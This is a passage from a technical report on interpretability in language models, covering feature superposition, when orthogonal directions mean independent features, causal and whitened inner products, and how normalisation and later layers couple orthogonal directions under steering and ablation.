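which is just what the feature's own contribution, |Wᵢ|²xᵢ, lacks. Real text fits in a small subspace only approximately, so some error remains for the bias and the ReLU to remove.

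This solution also needs smaller weights. If a network stores n features separately and filters out the interference, each vector needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. For a projection onto d dimensions, they add up to exactly d. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. Most language models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution with overlapping directions. As expected, Prieto and colleagues found that with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or personal names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when weight decay was added.

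Even the words that the network reconstructed badly fell into sensible groups, because their shared context was enough to place them. A meaningful position therefore does not show that a network can distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

### The circle of months

Prieto and colleagues also studied the names of the months. In Wikipedia, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and the other months follow the same cyclic pattern. When they applied PCA to the twelve month vectors of a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. No two months were orthogonal, but a linear decoder could still recover them, explaining 98 percent of their variation.

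Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for word-embedding models such as word2vec. These models give each word a single fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately

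(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The formula gives 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and −2 for words that never do. It gives 0 when they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. In these models, then, a right angle does indicate that two words are statistically independent, at least as a pair. In the toy network with two sets of ten, it indicated the reverse.

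Even in word-embedding models, the angle between two features can depend on the whole vocabulary, and not just on how those two features occur together, when dimensions are limited. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained two different months and found that the months still formed a circle at moderate numbers of dimensions. They explain that the time of year influences many other words as well, so January and February stay close because they appear with similar words, even if they never appear together.

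Features arranged in a circle can also be orthogonal without being independent. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle are 30 degrees apart, so January and April are orthogonal in its plane. But both directions describe the same quantity, the time of year, and equal amounts of January and April add up to a vector pointing halfway between February and March. The months also form a second, smaller circle, where adjacent months are 60 degrees apart and January and April are opposite, so the full dot product between January and April depends on both circles.

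Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, confirmed both circles in word embeddings from a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Their predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. They also extended the theory from cycles to other symmetries. For example, the way major and minor chords follow one another in 371 Bach chorales barely changes when all the chords are transposed or inverted. They used this symmetry to predict how chord embeddings are arranged, and the predictions had a cosine of 0.98 with the embeddings learned from the chorales.

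Such shapes can also form because they help with a calculation, even without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to learn. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second still arranged the cities as a map. Keeping only the map coordinates and replacing the rest of the city vectors with averages lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only the coordinates lowered it to 22 percent. A circle in a language model could come from correlations, from its use in calculation, or from both.

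### Do separate training runs agree?

If correlations determine the layout, networks trained on the same data from different random starting points should arrive at similar angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a small classifier. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to squeeze it through fewer dimensions than there were classes and then pick the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks for each of three kinds of data:

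- uncorrelated data, in which all the inputs were independent,
- paired data, in which evidence for one class always came with evidence for a partner class,
- globally correlated data, in which the classes formed a cycle and neighbours tended to be active together.

To compare two networks, they listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each one and calculated the correlation between the two lists. Rotating a network's whole internal space doesn't affect this measure. Ten networks give 45 comparisons, and these are the averages:

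| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Without correlations, the angles between features varied widely from one training run to the next. With paired data, the two features in each pair ended up at right angles, as in the 2022 experiments, but the other angles still varied. With global correlations, nearly all the angles stayed the same across runs. An angle that recurs across training runs therefore probably reflects something about the data, but it could be a right angle between two features that always occur together.

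This consistency affects whether input changes that fool one network also fool others. Stevinson and colleagues found small input changes that made one network choose the wrong class, then tried the same changes on other networks. The changes worked in 5 percent of attempts with uncorrelated data, 33 percent with paired data and 98 percent with global correlations.

When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the angles between classes were similar in every run, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to most others. But when they started from a network that had already learned from millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100 percent, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the earlier pattern came from the classes that the weaker networks confused.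 If so, the angles depend on correlations in what the network has computed by that layer, which can differ from those in the original data.

### How the two pictures fit together

In the 2022 experiments, correlated features were usually orthogonal, while in the 2026 experiments they were often close together. Prieto and colleagues produced both layouts from the same data by training ReLU networks with different numbers of dimensions. The data contained twelve artificial features correlated like the months of the year, so that neighbouring months often appeared together and opposite months rarely did.

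With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circular structure. With six to ten, the features formed antipodal pairs, each joining two months that rarely appeared together. With twelve, all the features were orthogonal to each other, so the angles no longer reflected the order of the months. In an ideal version of these layouts, the cosine between January and February is 0.87 in two dimensions, where the months form a single circle, and 0 in both six and twelve dimensions, although the correlation between the two months is the same in each case.

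These layouts match the order that Elhage and colleagues described as space increases. When space is very short, correlated features lie close together. With more space, they become orthogonal while anticorrelated features share dimensions, and with enough space no features have to overlap. A network can be short of space even when it has many unused dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions and increasing weight decay. Accounting for 95 percent of the variation in the network's internal vectors took 29 principal components with the weakest weight decay and only six with the strongest.

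The kind of correlation also matters. In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, paired features switch on together but take unrelated values. At p = 0.01, the difference between their values accounts for about 13 percent of the pair's total variation, and a network that merges the two features loses all of it. Prieto and colleagues point out that this is why PCA, which collapsed each pair into a single point, did so badly on this data. By contrast, topics and seasons link many words at once, so a few shared directions can capture much of what is predictable about all of them, and the network loses less when their directions overlap.

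The same network can arrange features differently depending on how often they occur. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer in Wikipedia. As they gave the network more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal while the numerals still overlapped in numerical order. Judging by the angles at that size, the months would look unrelated and the numerals related, although the members of each set are strongly correlated in the text.

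The task probably matters too. A network that reconstructs a list of words does better when "December" counts as evidence for "Christmas". In the classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, evidence for one class must not count towards another, even if the two always appear together, because the network has to pick the class with more evidence. Both considerations apply to a language model. It can use "December" to predict "Christmas", but it also has to avoid writing one word when the other is correct.

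Nobody yet knows in general when models learn each layout, and Prieto and colleagues list this as an open problem. There is some evidence that language models use the overlapping layout. Their features form clusters of related meanings, and Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months inside a large language model. Prieto and colleagues also obtained circles and clusters in a two-layer transformer, though they trained it to list the words seen so far rather than predict the next one. Other correlated features in the same models, especially common ones, could still be orthogonal. To find out whether two orthogonal directions in a language model represent features that occur independently, a researcher has to measure how often the features occur together in text.

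## Which inner product decides whether two directions are orthogonal?

The angles in the previous sections all come from the ordinary dot product, which is one of many possible inner products. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number measuring their overlap. It has the form

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀGb

where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. The Euclidean dot product is the case where G is the identity matrix. Two directions can be orthogonal under one G and far from orthogonal under another, and a zero means something different in each case. It might mean that two readings are uncorrelated in some collection of text, or that two concepts can vary freely of each other in the output.

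### The same behaviour with a different angle

Suppose tense and sentiment have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network reads them with probe vectors that are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now multiply every state x by the matrix

M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

which turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). To keep the readings the same, we also multiply each probe vector by the transpose of M⁻¹, because (M⁻ᵀr)·(Mx) = r·x. The table follows the state x = (3, 2) through this change.

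| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tense representation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sentiment representation | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tense probe | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sentiment probe | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Tense and sentiment readings | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Cosine between the representations | 0 | 0.71 |

Steering also works the same way in both layouts. Adding two units of the sentiment vector raises the sentiment reading by 2 and leaves the tense reading at 3. If every later matrix that reads the stream is adjusted as these probes were, the two networks behave identically. But someone who judged independence by Euclidean cosine would call the features independent in only one of them.

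Ablation by projection requires deciding what counts as perpendicular to the vector being removed. In the original layout, deleting the component along the tense vector gives (0, 2), and the readings are 0 and 2. In the new layout, the same procedure turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), but the readings are −2 and 2. The edit was meant to remove tense, but it changed the tense from past to present. Methods for erasing concepts therefore depend on the inner product in a way that plain steering doesn't, since steering only adds a vector.

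### Where a network leaves the choice open

This freedom is exact at the last step of a language model, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out. Let λ(x) be the model's final vector for a context x, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y, which is that token's row in the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The probability of y is proportional to

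exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

The model's output probabilities stay the same if we replace γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A and constant vector β. For a given x, this adds the same number to every token's score, which cancels in the softmax. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every A. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same freedom to place contexts and tokens in one shared space.

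Earlier in the network, normalisation layers restrict the choice. Most transformers rescale the stream before each block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The matrix M changes lengths unevenly. The vectors (3, 2) and (3, −2) both have length 3.61, but M stretches the first to 5.39 and shrinks the second to 2.24. RMSNorm would then divide them by different amounts, and no fixed change to the next matrix could correct for both. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling remain possible, because rotations and reflections preserve lengths and uniform scaling cancels in the division. All three preserve angles. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which restricts the choice a little further.

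The Euclidean angle between two directions in such a model's residual stream is therefore a property of the network rather than of the coordinates chosen to describe it. That doesn't make it the right measure of independence, because the normaliser uses Euclidean length but the blocks after it can read features along any directions.

Inside an attention head, the angle between two query directions is again arbitrary. The head computes query and key vectors from the residual stream, and their dot products determine how much one position attends to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode word order, which allows fewer such changes, but Yao and colleagues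 show that fixed angles still aren't meaningful in those models.

### Correlation as an inner product

Statistical dependence has an inner product of its own. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the stream vectors over some collection of text. The covariance between the readings along r and v is then

rᵀΣv

and it is zero when the two readings are uncorrelated in that text. The Euclidean dot product r·v gives the same answer for every pair only if the stream varies equally in all directions.

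Suppose tense and sentiment lie on the two coordinate axes, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The axes are orthogonal, but their readings are correlated, with covariance matrix Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The principal components are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.8, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.2. They are orthogonal and their readings are uncorrelated, but each one mixes tense with sentiment. Adding one unit of the first component raises both features by about 0.71.

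A third pair, the tense axis and the direction (−0.8, 1), has uncorrelated readings but is not orthogonal. The second direction measures sentiment minus the part that tense predicts.

| Directions | Euclidean cosine | Correlation of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Tense axis and sentiment axis | 0 | 0.8 |
| The two principal components | 0 | 0 |
| Tense axis and (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |

Only the first pair corresponds to the two features, and it is the only pair with correlated readings. Principal component analysis finds orthogonal directions with uncorrelated readings in any data, so having both properties can't show that directions correspond to separate features.

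Changing coordinates as in the M example leaves rᵀΣv the same, because Σ changes along with the probes, but changing the text can alter it. For representation vectors, the corresponding inner product uses the inverse matrix, aᵀΣ⁻¹b. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which means multiplying each by Σ^(−1/2) so that the data have variance 1 in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, whitening changes the cosine between the tense and sentiment vectors from 0 to −0.8. Whitening makes two concepts orthogonal only if the covariance matrix comes from data in which they are uncorrelated.

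### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose an inner product based on which concepts can vary separately in language. They treat a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays fixed, and define it by pairs of words. The concept male⇒female, for example, has the pairs "king" and "queen" and "actor" and "actress". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian. Causal separability does not depend on a model's vectors or on how often the combinations occur in text.

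Each concept W has two vectors. The unembedding representation γ_W is the common direction of differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). It works as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in a context x are a positive multiple of λ(x)ᵀγ_W. The embedding representation λ_W is a steering vector. Adding it to λ(x) should raise the probability of W without affecting any separable concept Z, which requires

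λ_Wᵀγ_W > 0 and λ_Wᵀγ_Z = 0

This is the same condition as for reading one feature without interference from another. Because it compares a steering vector with a probe, a change of coordinates can't affect it, though such a change can alter the angle between two steering vectors or between two probes.

A causal inner product is any inner product under which γ_W and γ_Z are orthogonal whenever W and Z are causally separable. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, such an inner product also converts probes into steering vectors. If the inner product is aᵀCb, multiplying the probe γ_W by C gives a vector that points along the steering vector λ_W.

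Finding C by measuring thousands of concepts would be impractical, so they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a token is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is much less plausible for running text. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on running text could pick up that correlation, but the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" would not contain it.

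Even with this assumption, one free number remains for each dimension, which makes 4,096 for the model they tested. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these numbers and take the simplest option,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors.

Under this inner product, the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal by definition, but concepts with orthogonal directions need not be causally separable. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found English⇒French nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish. Yet no word can have the value French for the first concept and German for the second. A researcher therefore can't set both freely, and they are not causally separable by the paper's definition.

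Orthogonality should also be interpreted cautiously because any set of linearly independent vectors is orthogonal under some inner product. One could construct such an inner product for 27 arbitrary, linearly independent directions in 4,096 dimensions. The inner product estimated from the vocabulary is more informative because the estimate uses no concept labels. If concepts known to be separable are orthogonal under it, the result is at least partly a discovery rather than a consequence of how the inner product was chosen.

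### What the estimated inner product shows in real models

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, capital letters and languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

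Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did language contrasts that shared a language. Capitalisation overlapped with several language contrasts, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns and English doesn't.

The Euclidean inner product did better in LLaMA-2 than the argument about A might suggest, since it also made most separable concepts roughly orthogonal. But it gave the contrast between frequent and infrequent words large overlaps with many unrelated concepts, and it didn't show the relation between English⇒French and the other contrasts that involve French. In Google's Gemma-2B, Euclidean angles didn't capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still worked, so a cosine can be informative in one model but not in another.

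To test steering, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts that "king" should complete. For "Long live the", adding the male⇒female vector at increasing strength made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman" instead. The log-odds of "King" over "king" did not change, so the edit affected sex without affecting capitalisation. This is causal independence of a limited kind. The edit comes after the last layer, where the change in log-odds between tokens y₀ and y₁ is exactly

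λ_Wᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

for every prompt. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry of the unembedding vectors a second time, and no later block has a chance to respond to the change.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three newer models in *When Language Representations Interact*. Contrasts that share no language were mostly near-orthogonal, although Marinov and colleagues warn that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this by itself. They put more weight on the departures from orthogonality, which were larger for related languages. Adding the vectors shifted the log-odds of words but gave limited control over the models' output. They conclude that languages are "largely separable but not independent".

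### A category at right angles to its subcategories

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. "Queen" is the female counterpart of "king", but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length.

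Their requirement is that steering towards "animal" must not change the relative odds of different animals. If the animal vector had a larger dot product with "dog" than with "cat", adding it would favour dogs. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Since the odds of mammals against other animals must also stay the same, the animal vector has to be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

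ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal

An example in whitened coordinates meets all these conditions. Let ℓ_animal = (1, 0) and ℓ_mammal = (1, 1). Mammal words are at (1, 1), other animal words at (1, −1), and all remaining words at (0, 0). The animal and mammal vectors have a cosine of 0.71. The step from the animal vector to the mammal vector is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the animal vector.

Adding the animal vector raises the score of every animal word by 1, so the odds of mammals against other animals stay the same. Adding the step raises the scores of mammal words by 1, lowers those of other animal words by 1 and leaves all other words unchanged. This can change the total probability that the next word is an animal. If mammals start at 10 percent, other animals at 80 percent and all other words at 10 percent, adding the step lowers the total for animals from 90 to 85 percent. If mammals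 start at 80 percent and other animals at 10 percent, the total rises from 90 to 96 percent.

So even under the causal inner product, and with no later layers to interfere, steering along one of two orthogonal vectors can change the probability of the other vector's concept. The theory guarantees only that steering along the broader concept's vector doesn't change the narrower choice. It can't guarantee the reverse, because every mammal is an animal.

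Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For nearly all of them, the cosine between a parent's vector and the vector from the parent to the child was close to zero under the whitened inner product, but not under the Euclidean one. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

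They also added the vectors for three contrasts between broad categories and measured how much the log-odds changed, both for that contrast and for one within a subcategory. The figures are averages over many word pairs, with standard deviations:

| Steered contrast | Change | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
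| Scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly moved on average because individual word pairs shifted in both directions and the shifts cancelled out. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 3.4, so steering from plants to animals could easily favour one particular mammal over one particular reptile.

### Does whitening create the right angles by itself?

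Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality is weak evidence of what a model has learned. They found the same right angles when they repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated objects, and when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers.

Their explanation starts with an imaginary vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. Whitening can make all six letter vectors orthogonal to one another. Now invent a category called "blegg" that contains a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its letters' vectors, each of length 1, then

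- blegg·lant = 1/3,
- blegg·blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3,
- blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0.

The category vector is exactly orthogonal to the difference between the subcategory vector and the category vector, although neither direction means anything. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the calculation still holds approximately.

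Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments had too few baselines, and added several. Replacing the true parent with a random category gave cosines far from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. Shuffling the vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning, still gave right angles between parents and steps. This confirms the letter example's point that orthogonality appears whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

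In the most informative control, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70 percent of words, so that a child category's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines then fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembedding vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. The real vectors therefore contain some information about the hierarchy that arbitrary ones lack. But without this control, you can't tell from a right angle alone whether a category is meaningful or arbitrary.

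Golechha and colleagues also reported that joy and sadness looked orthogonal, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Park replied that the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above chance in 2,048 dimensions. This is reasonable under Park's theory, because both are emotions and should share a component. The contrast between them is the difference of their vectors, and one can still steer the model either way along it.

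Hierarchical geometry may also have a simpler source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts it from how often words appear near each other. In word embeddings, successive principal components separate the branches of WordNet from coarse to fine, and the same pattern extends to large language models. This account doesn't need concept directions to be exactly orthogonal, although the principal components are always orthogonal by definition.

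The evidence for the causal inner product is limited to certain concepts and to the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method handles only concepts whose examples are single tokens, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Sycophancy and truthfulness, which matter more to people who steer models, don't correspond to pairs of single words either. The estimate of the inner product comes from the unembedding vectors, so it applies to the final layer. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the internal layers, where most steering takes place, as an open question.

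### Why Euclidean angles often track meaning anyway

If the loss does not determine the inner product, it is surprising that Euclidean angles worked as well as they did in LLaMA-2. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) attribute this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

Gradient descent depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the loss does not. When token y follows context x in the training data, the update adds a small multiple of λ(x) to γ(y). In coordinates changed by a matrix A, the same rule would add a multiple of A⁻ᵀλ(x) to Aγ(y). In the original coordinates, this update is a multiple of A⁻¹A⁻ᵀλ(x), which equals λ(x) for every context only if A is a rotation or reflection. Two models that start with identical behaviour but different coordinates can therefore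 learn different things, and the Euclidean inner product has a special role in what they learn.

Jiang and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model of language. Each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each context fixes some of them and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, fixes royalty but not sex. Predicting the next token therefore implicitly involves classifying contexts by the concepts they fix. If two tokens differ in only one concept, the difference between their unembedding vectors must have a large positive dot product with the embeddings of contexts where the concept is present, and a large negative one where it is absent.

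If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns the difference between two tokens' vectors towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. This direction is unique, so all pairs of tokens that differ in the concept end up with parallel differences. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss. They also show that the same tendency can make independent concepts almost orthogonal in the Euclidean sense. In their simulations, linear representations appeared even with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, and LLaMA-2 matched some of the theory's predictions.

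This is a plausible reason to use Euclidean cosines as a rough guide. But the tendency depends on simplifying assumptions, and the result for Gemma-2B shows that it can fail. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix to look up tokens' starting vectors and to score the next token. Also, Jiang and colleagues argue from independence to orthogonality, which doesn't justify inferring independence from orthogonality.

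### Which changes of coordinates should a claim survive?

Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a model's representations should state which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group if one can combine and undo them without leaving the set. Three groups are common:

| Group | Changes it allows | What they preserve |
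|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces |
| Similarity | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | Also angles, including right angles |
| Isometry | Rotation, reflection and a shift | Also lengths and distances |

A claim that two directions are orthogonal makes sense only if the permitted changes of coordinates are similarities or isometries, but a claim that a linear probe can recover a feature holds under any affine change. Any claim about the model must also hold under every change that the architecture allows without altering the model's behaviour. A Euclidean angle between queries doesn't meet this requirement, because queries and keys can be transformed together without altering that behaviour. This symmetry doesn't rule out any angle in the residual stream.

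Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis requires an inner product. Much of the evidence for them does, however. Computing a difference of means doesn't require one, but comparing two such differences by cosine does, as does principal component analysis. Comparing a probe with a steering vector is especially risky. Both are lists of d numbers, but a change of coordinates that multiplies the steering vector by A multiplies the probe by A⁻ᵀ, so the cosine between them depends on the coordinates unless someone has justified a particular inner product.

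A single study can change its assumptions partway through. Yao and colleagues cite Arditi and others' work on the direction for refusing harmful requests. Arditi and others added the vector to the residual stream at its original length, then rescaled it to length 1 and deleted the stream's component along it. Both interventions worked, and the researchers took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the deletion depends only on the line the vector lies along and on what counts as perpendicular to that line.

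## Why does changing one direction affect an orthogonal one in later layers?

Even a well-chosen inner product compares two directions only at a single layer. If someone edits the residual stream along one direction at layer 10 of a 30-layer model, the next 20 layers take the edited stream as input and can change the component along an orthogonal direction, which the edit itself did not change.

### Following a small change through the network

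The first block after the edit turns x into x + f₁(x), where f₁(x) is the block's output. A small change δ in x also changes the block's output, by about F₁δ, where F₁ is the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) of f₁ at x. The total change after the block is δ + F₁δ, or (I + F₁)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The next block multiplies this by I + F₂, and so on. After n blocks the change has become Jδ, with

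J = (I + Fₙ) … (I + F₂)(I + F₁)

If the original change was α units along v, the later reading along r changes by about α rᵀJv. For two blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives

rᵀJv = r·v + rᵀF₁v + rᵀF₂v + rᵀF₂F₁v

Orthogonality makes the first term zero, which is the one-step identity from the start of the report. The other terms depend on the blocks. In the second and third terms, a single block turns a change along v into a change along r. In the last term, the first block turns a change along v into a change along some other direction, and the second block turns that into a change along r. This can happen even if neither block links v to r by itself.

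The number of terms doubles with every block. Ten layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, give 2²⁰ terms, or about a million, and making r and v orthogonal removes one of them. Many of the others may be tiny or cancel out, but orthogonality doesn't guarantee this. The remaining terms make it less surprising that the steering vectors in *Behavioral Couplings* could bring out a second behaviour even when they were orthogonal to its direction at every layer. The projection removed the direct overlap at each layer but didn't change the blocks. Two directions that overlap can also have rᵀJv = 0 if later blocks happen to cancel the overlap.

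*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates J by averaging the derivatives over 1,000 prompts. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring matrix directly to the stream at an earlier layer, which is equivalent to treating J as the identity. At some earlier layers, the logit lens produces uninterpretable words while the averaged J produces meaningful ones, so the terms that orthogonality does not remove are probably not negligible. But J is different for every input, so an average near zero could result from a strong positive effect on some prompts and a strong negative one on others.

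The formula also holds only for small changes, but steering and ablation often make large ones. The examples below therefore use exact numbers, with v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1).

### Normalisation

Normalisation alone can make an edit along one direction change the reading along an orthogonal one. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with 3 along v and 4 along r, and the model scales it to length 1. The next block receives (0.6, 0.8). If the component along v is deleted first, the stream becomes (0, 4) and the block receives (0, 1). The reading along r rises from 0.8 to 1.0, although the edit left the stream's component along r at 4. RMSNorm uses a different scale, but the rise is still 25 percent.

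*Readout is not Recovery* (2026) notes that changing one coordinate before RMSNorm can rescale every coordinate after it. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), nearly all the open models it analysed normalise the inputs to both attention and MLP blocks in this way, so neither block receives any information about the residual stream vector's length.

If the component along v accounts for a share s of the squared length, deleting it before normalisation multiplies every normalised reading orthogonal to v by 1/√(1 − s). In the example, s is 0.36, so those readings grow by 25 percent. Deleting a component with 1 percent of the squared length would increase them by only 0.5 percent. Normalisation therefore causes the deletion to affect all orthogonal directions, but usually not by much.

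A small rescaling can still matter at the end of the model, where it applies to large scores. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied why removing an attention head often changes the output less than the head's own contribution would suggest. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the final normalisation amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and no other component responds, the correct token's score changes by

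(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S is 2 percent larger than S′. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the expected −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for about 30 percent of the compensation they measured.

### A neuron that turns one direction into another

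Now leave out normalisation and suppose that the next MLP contains a neuron that reads the stream along v and writes

ReLU(v·x − 1)

along r. The table follows the stream (3, 4) through this neuron with and without an edit.

| Edit | Stream before the neuron | Stream after the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (3, 6) |
| Delete the component along v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Delete the component along r | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |

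Deleting v lowers the later reading along r from 6 to 4, but deleting r leaves the reading along v at 3. Cosine similarity can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both orders. The formula does show it, since rᵀJv is 1 and vᵀJr is 0 while the neuron is active. Ong and colleagues also found asymmetric effects in real models, where steering one behaviour can raise another while steering the second lowers the first.

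The last row also shows that the neuron adds 2 units back along r after the deletion. Ablating a direction once therefore doesn't keep it out of the stream, which is a reason to repeat the ablation at every layer.

A test's result depends on the size and sign of the edit. If v·x is 0.5, the neuron is inactive, and deleting v or adding a very small amount of it doesn't change the component along r. But adding 2 units of v raises v·x to 2.5, and the neuron writes 1.5 along r. Someone who tested only ablation would wrongly conclude that steering along v doesn't affect r.

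In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured connections of this kind in four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between their normal activation (λ = 1) and the activation they would have for a matching statement with the opposite truth value (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. These directions came from a set chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity.

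For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably along a line,

contribution = a + γλ

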